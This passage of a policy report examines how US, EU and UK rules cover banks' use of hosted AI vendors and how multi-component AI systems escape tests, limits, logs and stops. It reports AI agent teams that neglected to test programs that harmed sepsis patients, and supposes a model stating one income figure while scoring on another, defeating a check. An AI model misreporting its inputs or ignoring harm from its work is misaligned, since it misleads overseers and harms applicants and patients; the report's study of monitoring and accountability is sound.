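American bank supervisors also hold banks responsible for models they buy, but they have recently made their guidance less demanding. On 17 April, the Federal Reserve issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, jointly with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The new guidance replaced SR 11-7, which American banks had used since 2011 as the basis for checking their models.

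SR 26-2 describes validation as checking that a model works as expected and finding its limitations, generally before the bank first uses it. The bank or an outside party can do the validation. Under the guidance, the bank should understand a vendor product's design, the data behind it and its performance, even if the vendor does not hand over its code, data or methods. The bank should also keep checking that the product remains accurate.

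A bank can check a vendor's credit model without seeing the code by comparing its predictions with results. Suppose the model gives each of 1,000 borrowers a 5% chance of defaulting within a year. About 50 should default. If 90 do, the model is almost certainly wrong about this group, or conditions have changed. But the bank has to wait a year to find out, and it learns nothing about the applicants it refused, since they never had a loan to repay. Scoring the same applications with a second model can reveal disagreements sooner, although it does not show which model is right.

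The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell describes the expectations for vendor models as "streamlined" compared with SR 11-7. They are aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets and are not enforceable. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, but they can act if poor control of a model leads to a violation of law or to unsafe or unsound practices.

A footnote in SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI, because these are new and changing quickly, and leaves each bank to decide on suitable controls for them. If the bank in the example were American, SR 26-2 would cover a conventional scoring formula bought from a vendor, but not a language model whose planner and sub-agents produce the same kind of score. The guidance on missing code and data therefore applies to the product that is usually easier to check. The OCC also withdrew its 1997 examination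 guidance on credit scoring models the same day, according to its *Model Risk Management* (2026).

The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that the agencies were right to remove a framework that suited language models poorly, but wrong to put nothing in its place. It predicts that examiners will still ask banks how they test and challenge generative AI. The criticism is fair, because a bank could face those questions without knowing what counts as a good answer. The article also notes that the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, concluded that SR 11-7 was legally a rule despite being labeled guidance. A disclaimer may therefore not settle a document's legal force.

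The agencies promised in April to request information "in the near future" about banks' use of AI, including the excluded kinds. The request was still planned in May, when Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) noted that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, wanted to know whether existing guidance was "fit for the future". The agencies do not appear to have issued the request by early December.

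### The OCC's questions about "Super Intelligence"

The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November 2026 with a framework for its examiners, *Super Intelligence* (2026). The title is the term that a presidential order introduced for all AI, so the framework covers ordinary products as well as very advanced ones, though it is mostly about generative and agentic systems. The OCC groups its sixteen components under purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance.

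The main principle is that controls could become stricter as the possible harm increases, with technical sophistication mattering less. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff write drafts. By that standard, a hosted model would deserve more attention when it places orders than when it summarises meetings.

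The OCC groups vendor risk with testing, documentation, auditability and internal audit under assurance, which means evidence that controls continue to work. An examiner who follows this grouping would treat gaps in the bank's knowledge of its vendor as missing evidence for its controls. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), how often a bank runs checks and how independent they are may depend on how often a model changes, how much its answers vary and how far the bank relies on models that a third party continually updates.

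A record of the system's purpose is a useful starting point for an audit. Before deployment and after a material change, a bank may write down what the system is allowed to do, who can use it, which data it can reach and when a person must review or suspend it. An auditor could then compare that document with what happened. Morrison Foerster also lists internal reports on significant changes, incidents and breaches of controls. Monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm.

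To be resilient, a bank may plan and test how it would detect and contain a failure, suspend the system, keep serving customers and repair the damage. The plans may cover outside AI agents that reach the bank through its website or other channels, which could include a customer's agent as well as the vendor's.

The OCC's supervisory framework sets no expectations for banks, and banks do not have to assess themselves against it (Newsroom America, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use*, 2026). It also gives banks no right to a vendor's logs. Its practical effect will depend on what examiners ask and how they react when a bank answers that the vendor would not provide the information.

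State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and in September their umbrella group published questions, document requests and risk tiers for AI examinations (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). The Federal Reserve and two other regulators have been asking banks whether they can control increasingly autonomous systems, according to unnamed sources (Anand, Seers and Wilkes, 2026, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*). Some state attorneys general want Congress to go further. Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, contrasts their demands with a year in which federal agencies kept agentic AI out of their guidance.

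### A proposal that would ask less of banks

Separate US guidance also covers vendors as "third parties", meaning outside companies that a bank relies on. On 11 September 2026, the federal agencies proposed to replace the 2023 version. They later extended the comment deadline from November to 16 December, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). The 2023 guidance stays in place until the agencies finish replacing it.

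Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) describes a proposal that moves away from detailed procedures. Banks would remain liable for what their suppliers do when carrying out regulated banking activities. But the proposal drops the special category of "critical activities" and the lists of points to consider in contracts. Examiners would give weight to a bank's "reasonable judgment" about risk. The guidance would remain non-binding.

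One change directly affects hosted systems. If a vendor does not allow visits or cannot share some of the information a bank requests, the bank may now decide that other factors make up for it. This could be reasonable if, for example, the bank uses the system only to draft letters or can easily check every answer. But the change could also weaken the bank's negotiating position, because it could no longer argue as convincingly that its regulator requires the information.

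Small banks already struggle with their suppliers. In *Bulletin 2025-39* (2025), the OCC asked community banks about difficulties with contract terms, oversight and access to data. On the day of the September proposal, the agencies also addressed "core" providers, the companies that run banks' basic account systems. They said these firms sometimes give banks little transparency and can disrupt banks' checks on them, according to *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers* (Campbell, 2026). If small banks cannot get answers from companies whose main customers are banks, they will probably find it harder to get them from an AI developer for which banking is a sideline.

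The vendor of a hosted system also has its own suppliers. It may rent servers from a cloud company and buy price data from a market-data firm. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Joint Trade TPRM Roundtable* (2026) asks regulators to clarify where a bank's duty to supervise this chain ends. The association represents banks and would like a narrower duty, but banks do face a practical problem, because a bank has no contract with the data firm and may not know its name.

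### Rights the EU requires in the contract

EU law goes further than the American guidance by requiring a bank's contracts to contain certain terms. The Digital Operational Resilience Act, or DORA, has applied since January 2025. It aims to keep financial firms operating during computer failures and cyberattacks, and it covers digital services that firms receive from other companies, which almost certainly include hosted AI systems.

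The bank remains fully responsible under DORA, as under RTS 6. It must keep a register of its contracts for such services and give it to supervisors on request. Every contract must describe the service, state where the supplier provides it and processes data, and require the supplier to cooperate with the bank's supervisors.

The terms are stronger for a "critical or important" function, broadly one whose failure would seriously damage the bank's finances, its services or its compliance with the law. Scoring 200,000 loan applications a day would very probably qualify. The contract must then let the bank, an auditor it appoints and its supervisor inspect the supplier without restriction and copy relevant documents. If an inspection would affect other customers' rights, the parties can agree on another form of assurance. Banks can also audit a supplier jointly. They can use certificates and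 reports from outside auditors too, but should not rely on these alone indefinitely.

These rights are much broader than a bank could expect to negotiate. An auditor might use them to examine the router's settings or check when the system switched to a smaller model. But the auditor still cannot obtain a record that the vendor never made, and DORA does not list the events that an AI system should log.

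DORA also requires an exit plan and a transition period during which the supplier keeps providing the service. This gives the bank time to find a replacement, but the bank cannot take the model to a new vendor, so if it switches, it will have to test a different system and set new limits. Some applicants may get different scores.

### Direct oversight of critical suppliers

Besides regulating banks' contracts, DORA lets the EU's three financial supervisory authorities oversee the most important suppliers directly. They use the banks' registers to see how many firms depend on each supplier and how hard it would be to replace. One authority leads oversight of each designated supplier and can demand information, carry out inspections and recommend changes. A designated supplier from outside the EU must set up a subsidiary there within twelve months for financial firms to keep using it.

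The first list, published in November 2025, had 19 companies. It included Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, which all sell access to AI models, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. The authorities update the list every year, so they could add AI developers as banks come to depend on them. A bank that buys a model through one of these cloud companies already has a supplier under direct oversight, though a different company may have developed the model.

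The lead authority has limited powers. It can impose daily penalties of up to 1% of a supplier's average daily worldwide turnover, for at most six months, if the supplier withholds information or obstructs an inspection. Its recommendations are not binding, but the supplier has 60 days to say that it will follow them or explain why not. If the supplier refuses, national supervisors can, as a last resort, order banks to suspend their use of the service, so even the EU's direct oversight of suppliers ultimately acts through deployers.

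Britain has a similar regime for "critical third parties", which took effect in January 2025 but applies only to companies that the Treasury designates. The Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA can then set binding rules for a designated company's services to the financial sector, require it to test how it would cope with disruption and make it report serious incidents. They can also publicly censure it and, in serious cases, restrict its services to financial firms.

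These powers are arguably stronger than the EU's recommendations, but they have no effect until the Treasury designates the companies they cover. In January 2026, a parliamentary committee complained that the Treasury had not designated any and urged it to designate the critical AI and cloud providers by the end of the year. An Amazon Web Services outage had disrupted several British banks the previous October.

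Both regimes are mainly about resilience. An overseer would check whether the loan scorer could keep running after the loss of a data centre and whether the vendor had protected it against hackers, so a system that consistently gives wrong scores could pass.

### How the AI Act divides the duties

The AI Act does cover the quality of the scores. Responsibility under the Act depends mostly on who made the system or changed its intended purpose, whereas under RTS 6 it depends on who trades. Article 25 of the Act lists when a customer takes over the provider's duties.

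| What happens to the loan scorer | Who is the provider |
|---|---|
| The vendor sells it as a loan scorer and the bank uses it unchanged | Vendor |
| The bank puts its own name or trademark on it | Bank, though a contract can divide the duties differently |
| The bank modifies it substantially | Bank |
| The bank turns a general-purpose system into a loan scorer | Bank |

Under the second row, a bank might unexpectedly become a provider if its marketing department renames the vendor's product after the bank, even if nobody changes the code.

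A vendor does not have to help such a bank if it has clearly ruled out high-risk uses, but it could be uncertain whether a policy does this. OpenAI's usage policy of October 2025, for example, bars customers from automating high-stakes credit decisions without human review. Because it allows these decisions when a person is involved, it probably does not clearly rule them out. A vendor that wants the exception would have to write a firmer ban and give up sales for those uses.

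Article 25 also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its AI, tools or other components. The agreement must specify the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply with the Act. It would cover the supplier of the vendor's income calculator if the vendor is the provider, or the vendor itself if the bank is the provider. The Article still protects trade secrets, so the two sides could argue for a long time about whether the router's settings are necessary information or a secret.

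Developers of general-purpose models have some duties regardless of how a customer uses the model. Since August 2025 they have had to give companies that build on their models documentation of what the models can and cannot do. In August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to fine developers for breaches. The documentation helps the bank understand the model, but it need not describe how the vendor has set up the other parts of the hosted system, which include a planner, tools and a filter.

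### What vendors' standard contracts offer

Large AI developers publish standard terms for business customers, and banks can negotiate additions. The table compares the terms DORA requires for critical functions with what OpenAI and Anthropic generally offered in their standard terms and documentation in 2025.

| Subject | What DORA requires for a critical function | What the standard terms and documentation offered |
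|---|---|---|
| Audit | Inspection by the bank, its auditor and its supervisor | Outside auditors' reports on security, and audit rights over personal data |
| Logs | Copies of relevant documents; no list of AI events | Tools for recording some administrative actions and customers' own use; no general right to internal routing records |
| Changes | Notice of developments that could materially affect the service | Advance notice that a model will be retired; no general promise to announce every change behind it |
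| Supplier's liability | No set amount | Usually capped at about a year's fees |

The audit terms are narrower than they seem. The GDPR requires a company that processes personal data for a customer to allow audits of how it handles that data. A bank could confirm that the vendor stored an applicant's income securely without learning whether the vendor's system had misread it. The security reports have the same limitation.

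Anthropic promised in its documentation to give at least 60 days' notice before withdrawing a publicly released model. That may be enough time for the bank to test a successor if it has automated tests and a fallback. The promise does not cover other changes, such as a new safety filter or a retrained router.

Cloud companies that have sold to banks for years offer contract additions designed for financial regulation, which include audit and exit rights. A bank that buys an AI model from one of them may therefore get better terms than from the developer. It should check whether those rights cover the developer's part of the service or only the cloud company's own servers.

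The bank could ask for the most useful missing terms in a single clause. It would require the vendor to return the log fields that only the vendor can fill in, announce material changes to any component before they take effect, and keep its internal logs for as long as the bank keeps the loan file. A large bank might get this clause, but a small one would more likely have to accept the standard terms or go without the product.

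### Regulating vendors or working through deployers

The case for regulating through deployers is that the harm depends on the use. A bank might use the same model to draft a birthday message or to refuse somebody a mortgage, and only the bank knows which it is doing and what would happen if the answer were wrong. The bank can also set limits, add human review and keep a fallback. Supervisors already have powers over the bank, whereas the vendor may be on another continent. Making the bank answer for its suppliers also gives it a reason to choose good ones.

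The Consumer Bankers Association's *The Mythos Moment and What It Means for Banking* argues that existing guidance on models and third parties already covers the right questions, such as how a model works, how the bank tests it and who is accountable. It recommends adapting that guidance to models that change continually and to dependence on a few suppliers. This would suit the association's members, who would avoid a new set of rules, but the basic questions do apply to hosted AI, though banks would have to get many of the answers from the vendor.

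The strongest reason to regulate vendors directly is that making the bank responsible does not let it know when the router has changed. A supervisor could fine the bank every year without getting the information, unless the fines persuaded enough banks to leave the vendor. With few suppliers to choose from, the banks may accept the risk instead.

Direct regulation would also avoid a lot of repeated work. If 30 banks use the same loan scorer, 30 audit teams might ask the vendor for the same records, while one public inspector could examine them once. An inspector could also see how a vendor's mistake affects all 30 banks, while each bank knows only its own dependence on the vendor.

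Inspecting vendors has drawbacks. Inspectors would need expertise that financial supervisors find hard to recruit. Banks might treat an inspected vendor as safe for any purpose and do fewer checks themselves. Fixed requirements could become outdated or favour large vendors that can afford lawyers. Regulators also have little experience to judge by, since the EU made its first designations only in November 2025.

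For hosted systems, it is probably better to give each side duties over what it controls. The law would require the vendor to keep internal logs, announce material changes and disclose which model and version produced each consequential answer. The bank would remain responsible for deciding whether to use the system, limiting its actions and treating applicants properly. The bank would therefore be responsible for a missing order limit, but would not have to vouch for a router it has never seen.

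Banks can do some of this without waiting for new laws. DORA allows joint audits, and the American proposal would recognise groups of banks that manage supplier risk together. Thirty banks that shared one auditor would pay less and could negotiate as a much larger customer, though in the United States the vendor could still refuse them all.

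## What escapes these tools when work is split among internal components?

Even if the bank and its vendor both do their duties, a request can go wrong between two of the vendor's components. Tests, limits, logs and emergency stops usually apply to something with a clear boundary, such as a model, an order or a product. In the bank's hosted system, five components share the work, and each can pass its own check while the result still harms a client or an applicant.

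### When every component passes its test

Suppose each of the five components handles 99% of requests correctly, and a mistake by any one of them makes the final result wrong. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that all five get a request right is 0.99^5, or about 95.1%. At 200,000 requests a day, each component makes 2,000 mistakes, but the system returns about 9,800 wrong results. The system's success rate would be 99% if all five components always failed on the same requests, and 95% if no two ever did. A filter that caught earlier mistakes would also raise it.

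That calculation counts only mistakes by components, but some harms occur without any component making a mistake. Suppose an applicant earns €4,000 a month from a Swiss employer. The income calculator cannot verify foreign income, so it returns 0 with a note that a person should check. The planner has instructed the sub-agents to pass on only figures, because long comments had disrupted the scoring step. The first sub-agent passes on the 0 and drops the note. The second gives a low score, which is correct for an income of 0, and the filter confirms that the score is within the permitted range. The bank then refuses a loan to an applicant who could easily have repaid it.

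Every component followed its instructions and would pass a test based on them. An engineer could prevent the refusal by changing the calculator, the planner's instructions or the scoring step, but nobody responsible for only one of these has an obvious reason to do so. If one applicant in 500 has income from abroad, the system would treat 400 people a day this way. Knight Capital's router likewise never received information that another part of the system held.

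Dwork and Ilvento (2018) proved in *Fairness Under Composition* that fair components can form an unfair system. They call a component fair if it gives similar chances to people who are similar for the purpose of its decision. For example, suppose two advertisers compete for the only advert space on a website. One advertises a job and bids with a probability of 80% for each of two equally qualified people. The other sells household goods and bids with a probability of 50% for the first person and 10% for the second, because the first is more likely to buy. Each advertiser is fair by its own measure, but the seller wins whenever both bid, so the first person sees the job advert with a probability of (1 − 0.5) × 0.8, or 40%, and the second with a probability of (1 − 0.1) × 0.8, or 72%.

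A fraud check that removed some loan applications before scoring could have the same effect on equally creditworthy applicants. Dwork and Ilvento also show that components that look unfair can form a fair system, so a component's failed test does not prove that the whole system is unfair.

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, gives a similar proof about agents' abilities. If a forbidden result requires two abilities at once, two agents with one ability each can produce it together even though neither can alone. At the bank, one sub-agent might be able to read applicants' files and another to send emails, which would let them leak a file together. Spera acknowledges that security researchers have studied such combinations for decades. Of 900 recorded runs of AI systems with several tools, 42.6% contained a step that needed two or more earlier results at once. Such dependencies are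 therefore common, but the figure does not measure how often they cause harm.

Spera's method can quickly work out everything a system could reach, given a full list of the system's abilities and the rules for combining them. Only the vendor could supply that list for a hosted system. Spera works for the company Minerva CQ, and a provisional patent covers the method, so he may have a commercial interest in it.

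*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) extends the argument to people and organisations by treating safety as a property of the whole system in its setting. For the Swiss employee's application, that system would include the loan officer who confirms the refusal. The officer might notice the salary by looking at the form, but would miss it by checking only the score.

### Limits, logs and stops that cover one part

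Limits can fail in the same way. Suppose the bank blocks any order above €1 million. A client asks it to sell €500,000 of shares, but the planner misreads this as €5 million and divides the sale among ten sub-agents. Each sub-agent places an order for €500,000, so all ten orders pass.

ESMA expects firms to apply the limit to the parent order as well, which would stop this sale, but the €5 million parent order exists only on the vendor's servers. The bank can instead treat its own record of the client's instruction as the parent. The first order would then use up the client's €500,000, and the bank's software would block the second.

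A log at the edge of the product also misses important information that stays between components. The bank's record of the Swiss employee's application contains a form with a salary of €4,000, a low score and a refusal, but not the 0 or the dropped note. Nian and colleagues' proposal to mark each agent's words in the final text would not help much here, because a three-digit score is too short to carry a statistical signal and the note left no words in the output.

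Stopping one component may leave the rest running. If the vendor halts a sub-agent that is pricing orders badly, the other nine continue, and the planner may treat its task as unfinished and give it to a new sub-agent. Halting the planner instead might not stop sub-agents that already have their instructions.

Finally, a change to one component may not look like a change to the product. The vendor's old income calculator might have converted foreign salaries into euros without checking them. Its replacement handles them more carefully and probably does better on its own tests, but it introduces the 0 and the note that the sub-agent drops. The product keeps its name and its model version. ESMA's definition of a material change depends on whether behaviour may change, and the vendor might not realise that the product's behaviour had changed until somebody tested the new calculator with the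 other components.

### How finance defines the whole

Trading rules address part of this problem by covering more than individual programs. ESMA defines a trading strategy as decision logic that runs through one or more algorithms and autonomously pursues a trading objective. Its trading behaviour must be observable, testable and distinguishable from that of other strategies.

At the bank, the planner sets the size of each order and the sub-agent sets its price. Each could count as an algorithm because it sets a parameter of the order, but both belong to one strategy. The router sets no parameter directly, although its choice of model can affect all of them. Testing the whole strategy would also cover the router.

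ESMA warns against defining a strategy too broadly or too narrowly. Some firms might treat trading in many instruments on many exchanges as a single strategy, while others might claim to have thousands. Either practice makes it hard to compare firms, or to find the strategy behind a disruption when several algorithms are running at once. Both mistakes are easy to make with hosted AI. The bank could record everything it does through the vendor as one strategy, or count every sub-agent separately, even those that last only a few seconds.

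Article 15(2) of RTS 6 requires a firm to immediately count every order it sends to an exchange toward its limits. The firm must apply price limits both to each order and over a period of time. Where appropriate, it must also control its exposure to individual clients, instruments, traders and desks, and the exposure of the whole firm. These totals do not depend on how many programs took part.

The US Federal Reserve applies the same idea to models in its SR 26-2 guidance. It asks banks to judge model risk in aggregate as well as model by model, including how models interact and whether they share data, assumptions or methods. The guidance does not cover the bank's system because it excludes generative and agentic AI, but the bank can still use the principle. If the output filter relies on the same income calculator as the scoring step, the filter cannot catch the calculator's mistakes, and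 the bank should not count it as a separate safeguard.

The table shows how much of this the bank can apply to a system it cannot see into.

| Idea from finance | What the bank can do from outside | What requires sight of the components |
|---|---|---|
| A strategy can include several algorithms | Test "sell clients' shares by the close" as one strategy | Find which component caused an odd order |
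| Every order counts towards the limits | Add up all orders by client, share and day | Count actions that leave the vendor's servers by another route |
| Risk also has to be judged in aggregate | List which of its services depend on the vendor | Find data and assumptions that components share |
| A material change calls for new tests | Repeat the same requests and compare the results | Learn of the change before it takes effect |

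### How teams of AI agents lose track of the whole

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents with teams on the same jobs. In one job, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents worked from 400 patient records, and the researchers scored the program on another 100, 28 of them sepsis cases.

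The agents' goals were to catch at least 95% of the cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 a patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Treating only the 27 patients needed for the first goal would bring the average to $1,445, so no program could meet both goals and the agents had to choose between them.

In each team of nine AI agents, a project manager divided the job into eight parts and gave one to each of eight coders, who could not message one another. All nine agents ran on the same model. The researchers used five Claude models and typically ran each arrangement about 30 times per model.

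With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's programs caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agent's, which is equivalent to missing 16 or 17 more of the 28 patients. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but only 1 point for Sonnet 4.6 and 5 for Opus 4.1. In a second task, the agents built a news recommender that had to weigh page views against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, 3 points, and the others had gaps of 12 to 17. Testing a model alone, or in a team on a different task, would not have predicted these gaps.

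The researchers attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people to do less about a problem when others could also act. They had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent ran the finished program on real data, noticed that it was harming patients, and tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, for instance, teams did all three less often than single agents. Coders mostly kept to their assigned parts, which is often sensible because an agent that changes things outside its task can also cause harm.

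The table gives average results for the sepsis job. The last column is an estimate of how much of each gain came from testing the program, noticing harm and trying to fix it.

| Arrangement | Gain over the ordinary team, in percentage points | Share explained by testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | 24.1 | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5, not statistically significant | 74% |
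| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 76% |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 6% |
| Team with both a lead and a document | 31.8 | 62% |

The manager made one of the eight coders the safety lead, responsible for the safety of the finished program and allowed to change any file. The safety document, which the manager wrote before dividing up the work, seems to have helped in a different way, by making each coder more cautious. Using both was the most reliable remedy in both jobs, although it left Opus 4.6 with an 8-point gap on the recommender.

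Several plausible remedies did not reliably help. The coders still did worse when other agents reviewed their work, even if the reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety did not close the gap, and neither did requiring them to report concerns to the manager.

The study has some limits as evidence about a vendor's service, since all the models were Claude models, the agents wrote software instead of handling live requests, and the goals could not all be met together. Diffusion of responsibility also explained the recommender results less well. Still, the main failure, in which agents finish their own parts and nobody tests the whole, closely resembles the Swiss employee's refusal.

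*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studies agents that compete for a shared resource. Across 77 scenarios, it compares one agent that serves every user with teams in which each user has a separate agent. The study is only an analogy for a vendor's components, which normally work on the same request. The analogy fits the bank best when several sub-agents draw on one client's spending limit.

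Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that shared a computing budget and could message one another achieved 30% of the best possible result, compared with 64% for the single agent. Larger teams also had more idle members, with the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted falling from 66% in scenarios with four agents to 10% in those with sixteen.

A log of sent messages can mislead an investigator about what information an agent had when it acted. In another experiment, with shared food orders and bookings, one user made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. In at least 94% of the runs that ended in an order or booking, somebody had sent the request to the agent that placed it. But the request was in that agent's working context when it acted in only 47 to 67% of runs, depending on the model.

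### Following one request through every component

Zhang and colleagues, who traced a typical request through eight stages, argue that a system built on language models needs to be monitored as a whole while it runs. Filters and similar safeguards examine particular inputs, outputs or actions, so they can miss failures that develop across several stages. Testing before launch covers only the problems testers thought of. The proposed monitoring would collect records from every stage and look for connections between them. For the Swiss employee's application, it could compare the €4,000 on the form with the 0 in the scoring step, a check that no component made.

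Zhang and colleagues are mainly concerned with attacks, and they do not test their argument with an experiment. They acknowledge two obstacles. Using a language model to monitor every message would slow the service down, so they suggest starting with simple automatic checks and using a model only for doubtful cases. Outsiders with black-box access also cannot keep rigorous logs of the internal stages, so Zhang and colleagues ask cloud companies to offer an interface that reveals enough for monitoring without exposing the details of the model.

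This kind of monitoring needs a way to tell which records belong together. The bank's software could give each loan application a random number, called a trace identifier. Every component would copy the number into its messages and records, along with a reference to the step that triggered its own. An investigator could then search for the number to get the complete trace. It would show that the calculator returned 0 and a note, that the first sub-agent passed on only the 0, and that the second used that 0 to calculate a score.

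Recording the trace would take fairly little storage and time. If each application takes 20 steps and each step produces 5 kilobytes of text, 200,000 applications a day would produce about 20 gigabytes. At the speed measured in *Auditable Agents*, checking and recording 20 actions in a row would add roughly a sixth of a second. Confidentiality is likely to be a bigger obstacle, because the trace reveals how the vendor's product works. The vendor could keep the messages and give the bank only cryptographic commitments to them, so that an auditor could later check the messages against the commitments.

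Even a complete trace does not make the cause of a failure obvious. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 220 failed runs from three AI systems and had experts identify the component responsible and the step at which failure became inevitable, then asked AI tools to do the same. With full traces, the best method that only read the trace named the right component 65.9% of the time and the right step 30.3% of the time. With only the components' outputs, those figures fell to about 54% and 17%.

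In those tests, the tools were also given the correct answer to the task, which a bank seldom has for a credit score. Without that answer, the results with full traces fell to 59.1% and 26.1%. Rerunning parts of the failed task improved these results only slightly. The tests used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. However, *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that methods were much worse at identifying the step than the component. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that accuracy tends to fall as traces get longer.

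A search for the component at fault also assumes that there is one. Chen and colleagues' approach takes roles into account, so a later component is responsible if its job is to catch a mistake and it fails to. In the Swiss employee's case, no component had that job. An investigator could name the sub-agent that dropped the note, but it was following the planner's instructions.

### Testing the whole system

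The bank can test the whole system from outside. A random sample of 3,000 applicants would include about six with foreign income, and all of them would receive scores that were too low. The bank would notice only if somebody compared those scores with another assessment, such as a loan officer's. It would then know that the system treats these applicants badly, but not why.

Whole-system tests become expensive when the components change independently. If the vendor is using three versions of each of the five components, there are 3^5, or 243, combinations. Testing each one 3,000 times would take 729,000 requests, compared with 45,000 to test the 15 versions separately. At 10 cents a request, the larger test would cost about €73,000. A random sample of real requests covers the common combinations for much less, but may miss a rare one.

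Realistic tests of long tasks take far more computation than tests of single components. Paliskara and colleagues report that teams of Claude Opus 5 agents processed about 3.4 billion tokens in running 74 of their scenarios once each. A vendor could reasonably test each component first, since this finds simple faults with little computation, and run the larger tests only on versions that pass.

### Checking actions where they leave the system

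Limits and stops work best at a point that every action has to pass. For share orders, this is the bank's own trading software. It can add up the orders from all sub-agents and reject them all at once in an emergency, which makes it less urgent to halt the sub-agents one by one.

For loans, the equivalent point is where the score enters the bank's decision software. The bank could require the vendor to return the income figure behind each score, and hold any application where that figure differs from the one on the form by more than 10%. This check would catch the Swiss employee's application without revealing anything about the planner.

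Some experimental evidence supports checks at this point. Paliskara and colleagues reran orders and bookings that teams of agents had got wrong, this time blocking each one until the agent placing it had read all its messages. With Claude Opus 5, the teams then honoured the user's request in 73% of runs, compared with 46% when the researchers reran the same tasks without the block. With Sonnet 5, the figures were 62% and 30%.

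The main drawback is delay. If 2% of loan applications failed the income check, the bank would have to review 4,000 a day. That would take about 167 loan officers, each reviewing 24. A fault in the checking software could also hold up every order or loan, so the bank needs a backup.

Like any pre-trade control, such a check misses actions that look normal. It also misses anything that doesn't pass through the bank's trading software, such as emails that a tool might send directly from the vendor's servers. The bank would have to disable that tool or route its emails through a similar check.

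### Giving one person responsibility for the whole

In Srinivasan and colleagues' experiment, making everyone responsible for safety did not reliably help, but giving one lead authority over the whole program usually did. This suggests that the owner of a hosted service should be able to change any component or delay a release. The owner would also have to test the whole system after each change, which takes staff time and slows updates.

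The vendor and the bank would probably each need an owner. The vendor's owner can change the planner's instructions but may not know that the bank refuses applicants who score below 620. The bank's owner knows how the bank uses the score but has no authority over the planner. For the Swiss employee's application, the two would have to compare what the calculator's 0 means with what the bank does with the resulting score. The contract could require this comparison before each material change.

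An owner does not solve every coordination problem. In Paliskara and colleagues' experiment with orders and bookings, letting only a lead agent complete the transaction worked about as well as running the task again. A lead did help when the agents shared a computing budget, but even the best version with a lead beat the single agent only in groups of four and eight users, not sixteen. The leads were AI agents, so the results are only a rough guide to how a human owner would perform.

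### Steps that never become messages

A trace can record only what passes between components. Suppose the vendor replaces the planner and both sub-agents with one larger model that reads the form and the calculator's reply, then writes the score. The new trace has fewer entries, and it shows that the calculator's note reached the model in full. If the model gives the note no weight, the trace has no later message where an auditor could see that the note was dropped. The model's written reasoning might mention the note, but that would not establish whether the note affected the score.

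Using a single model also weakens the bank's income check. Previously, the vendor's software could return the figure one sub-agent had passed to the other. If the bank now asks the model which income it used, it can output €4,000 even though it scored the applicant as if they earned nothing. The figures would match, and the application would pass the check. A test of the whole system could still reveal the low score if the bank included applicants with foreign income and had somebody assess them separately.
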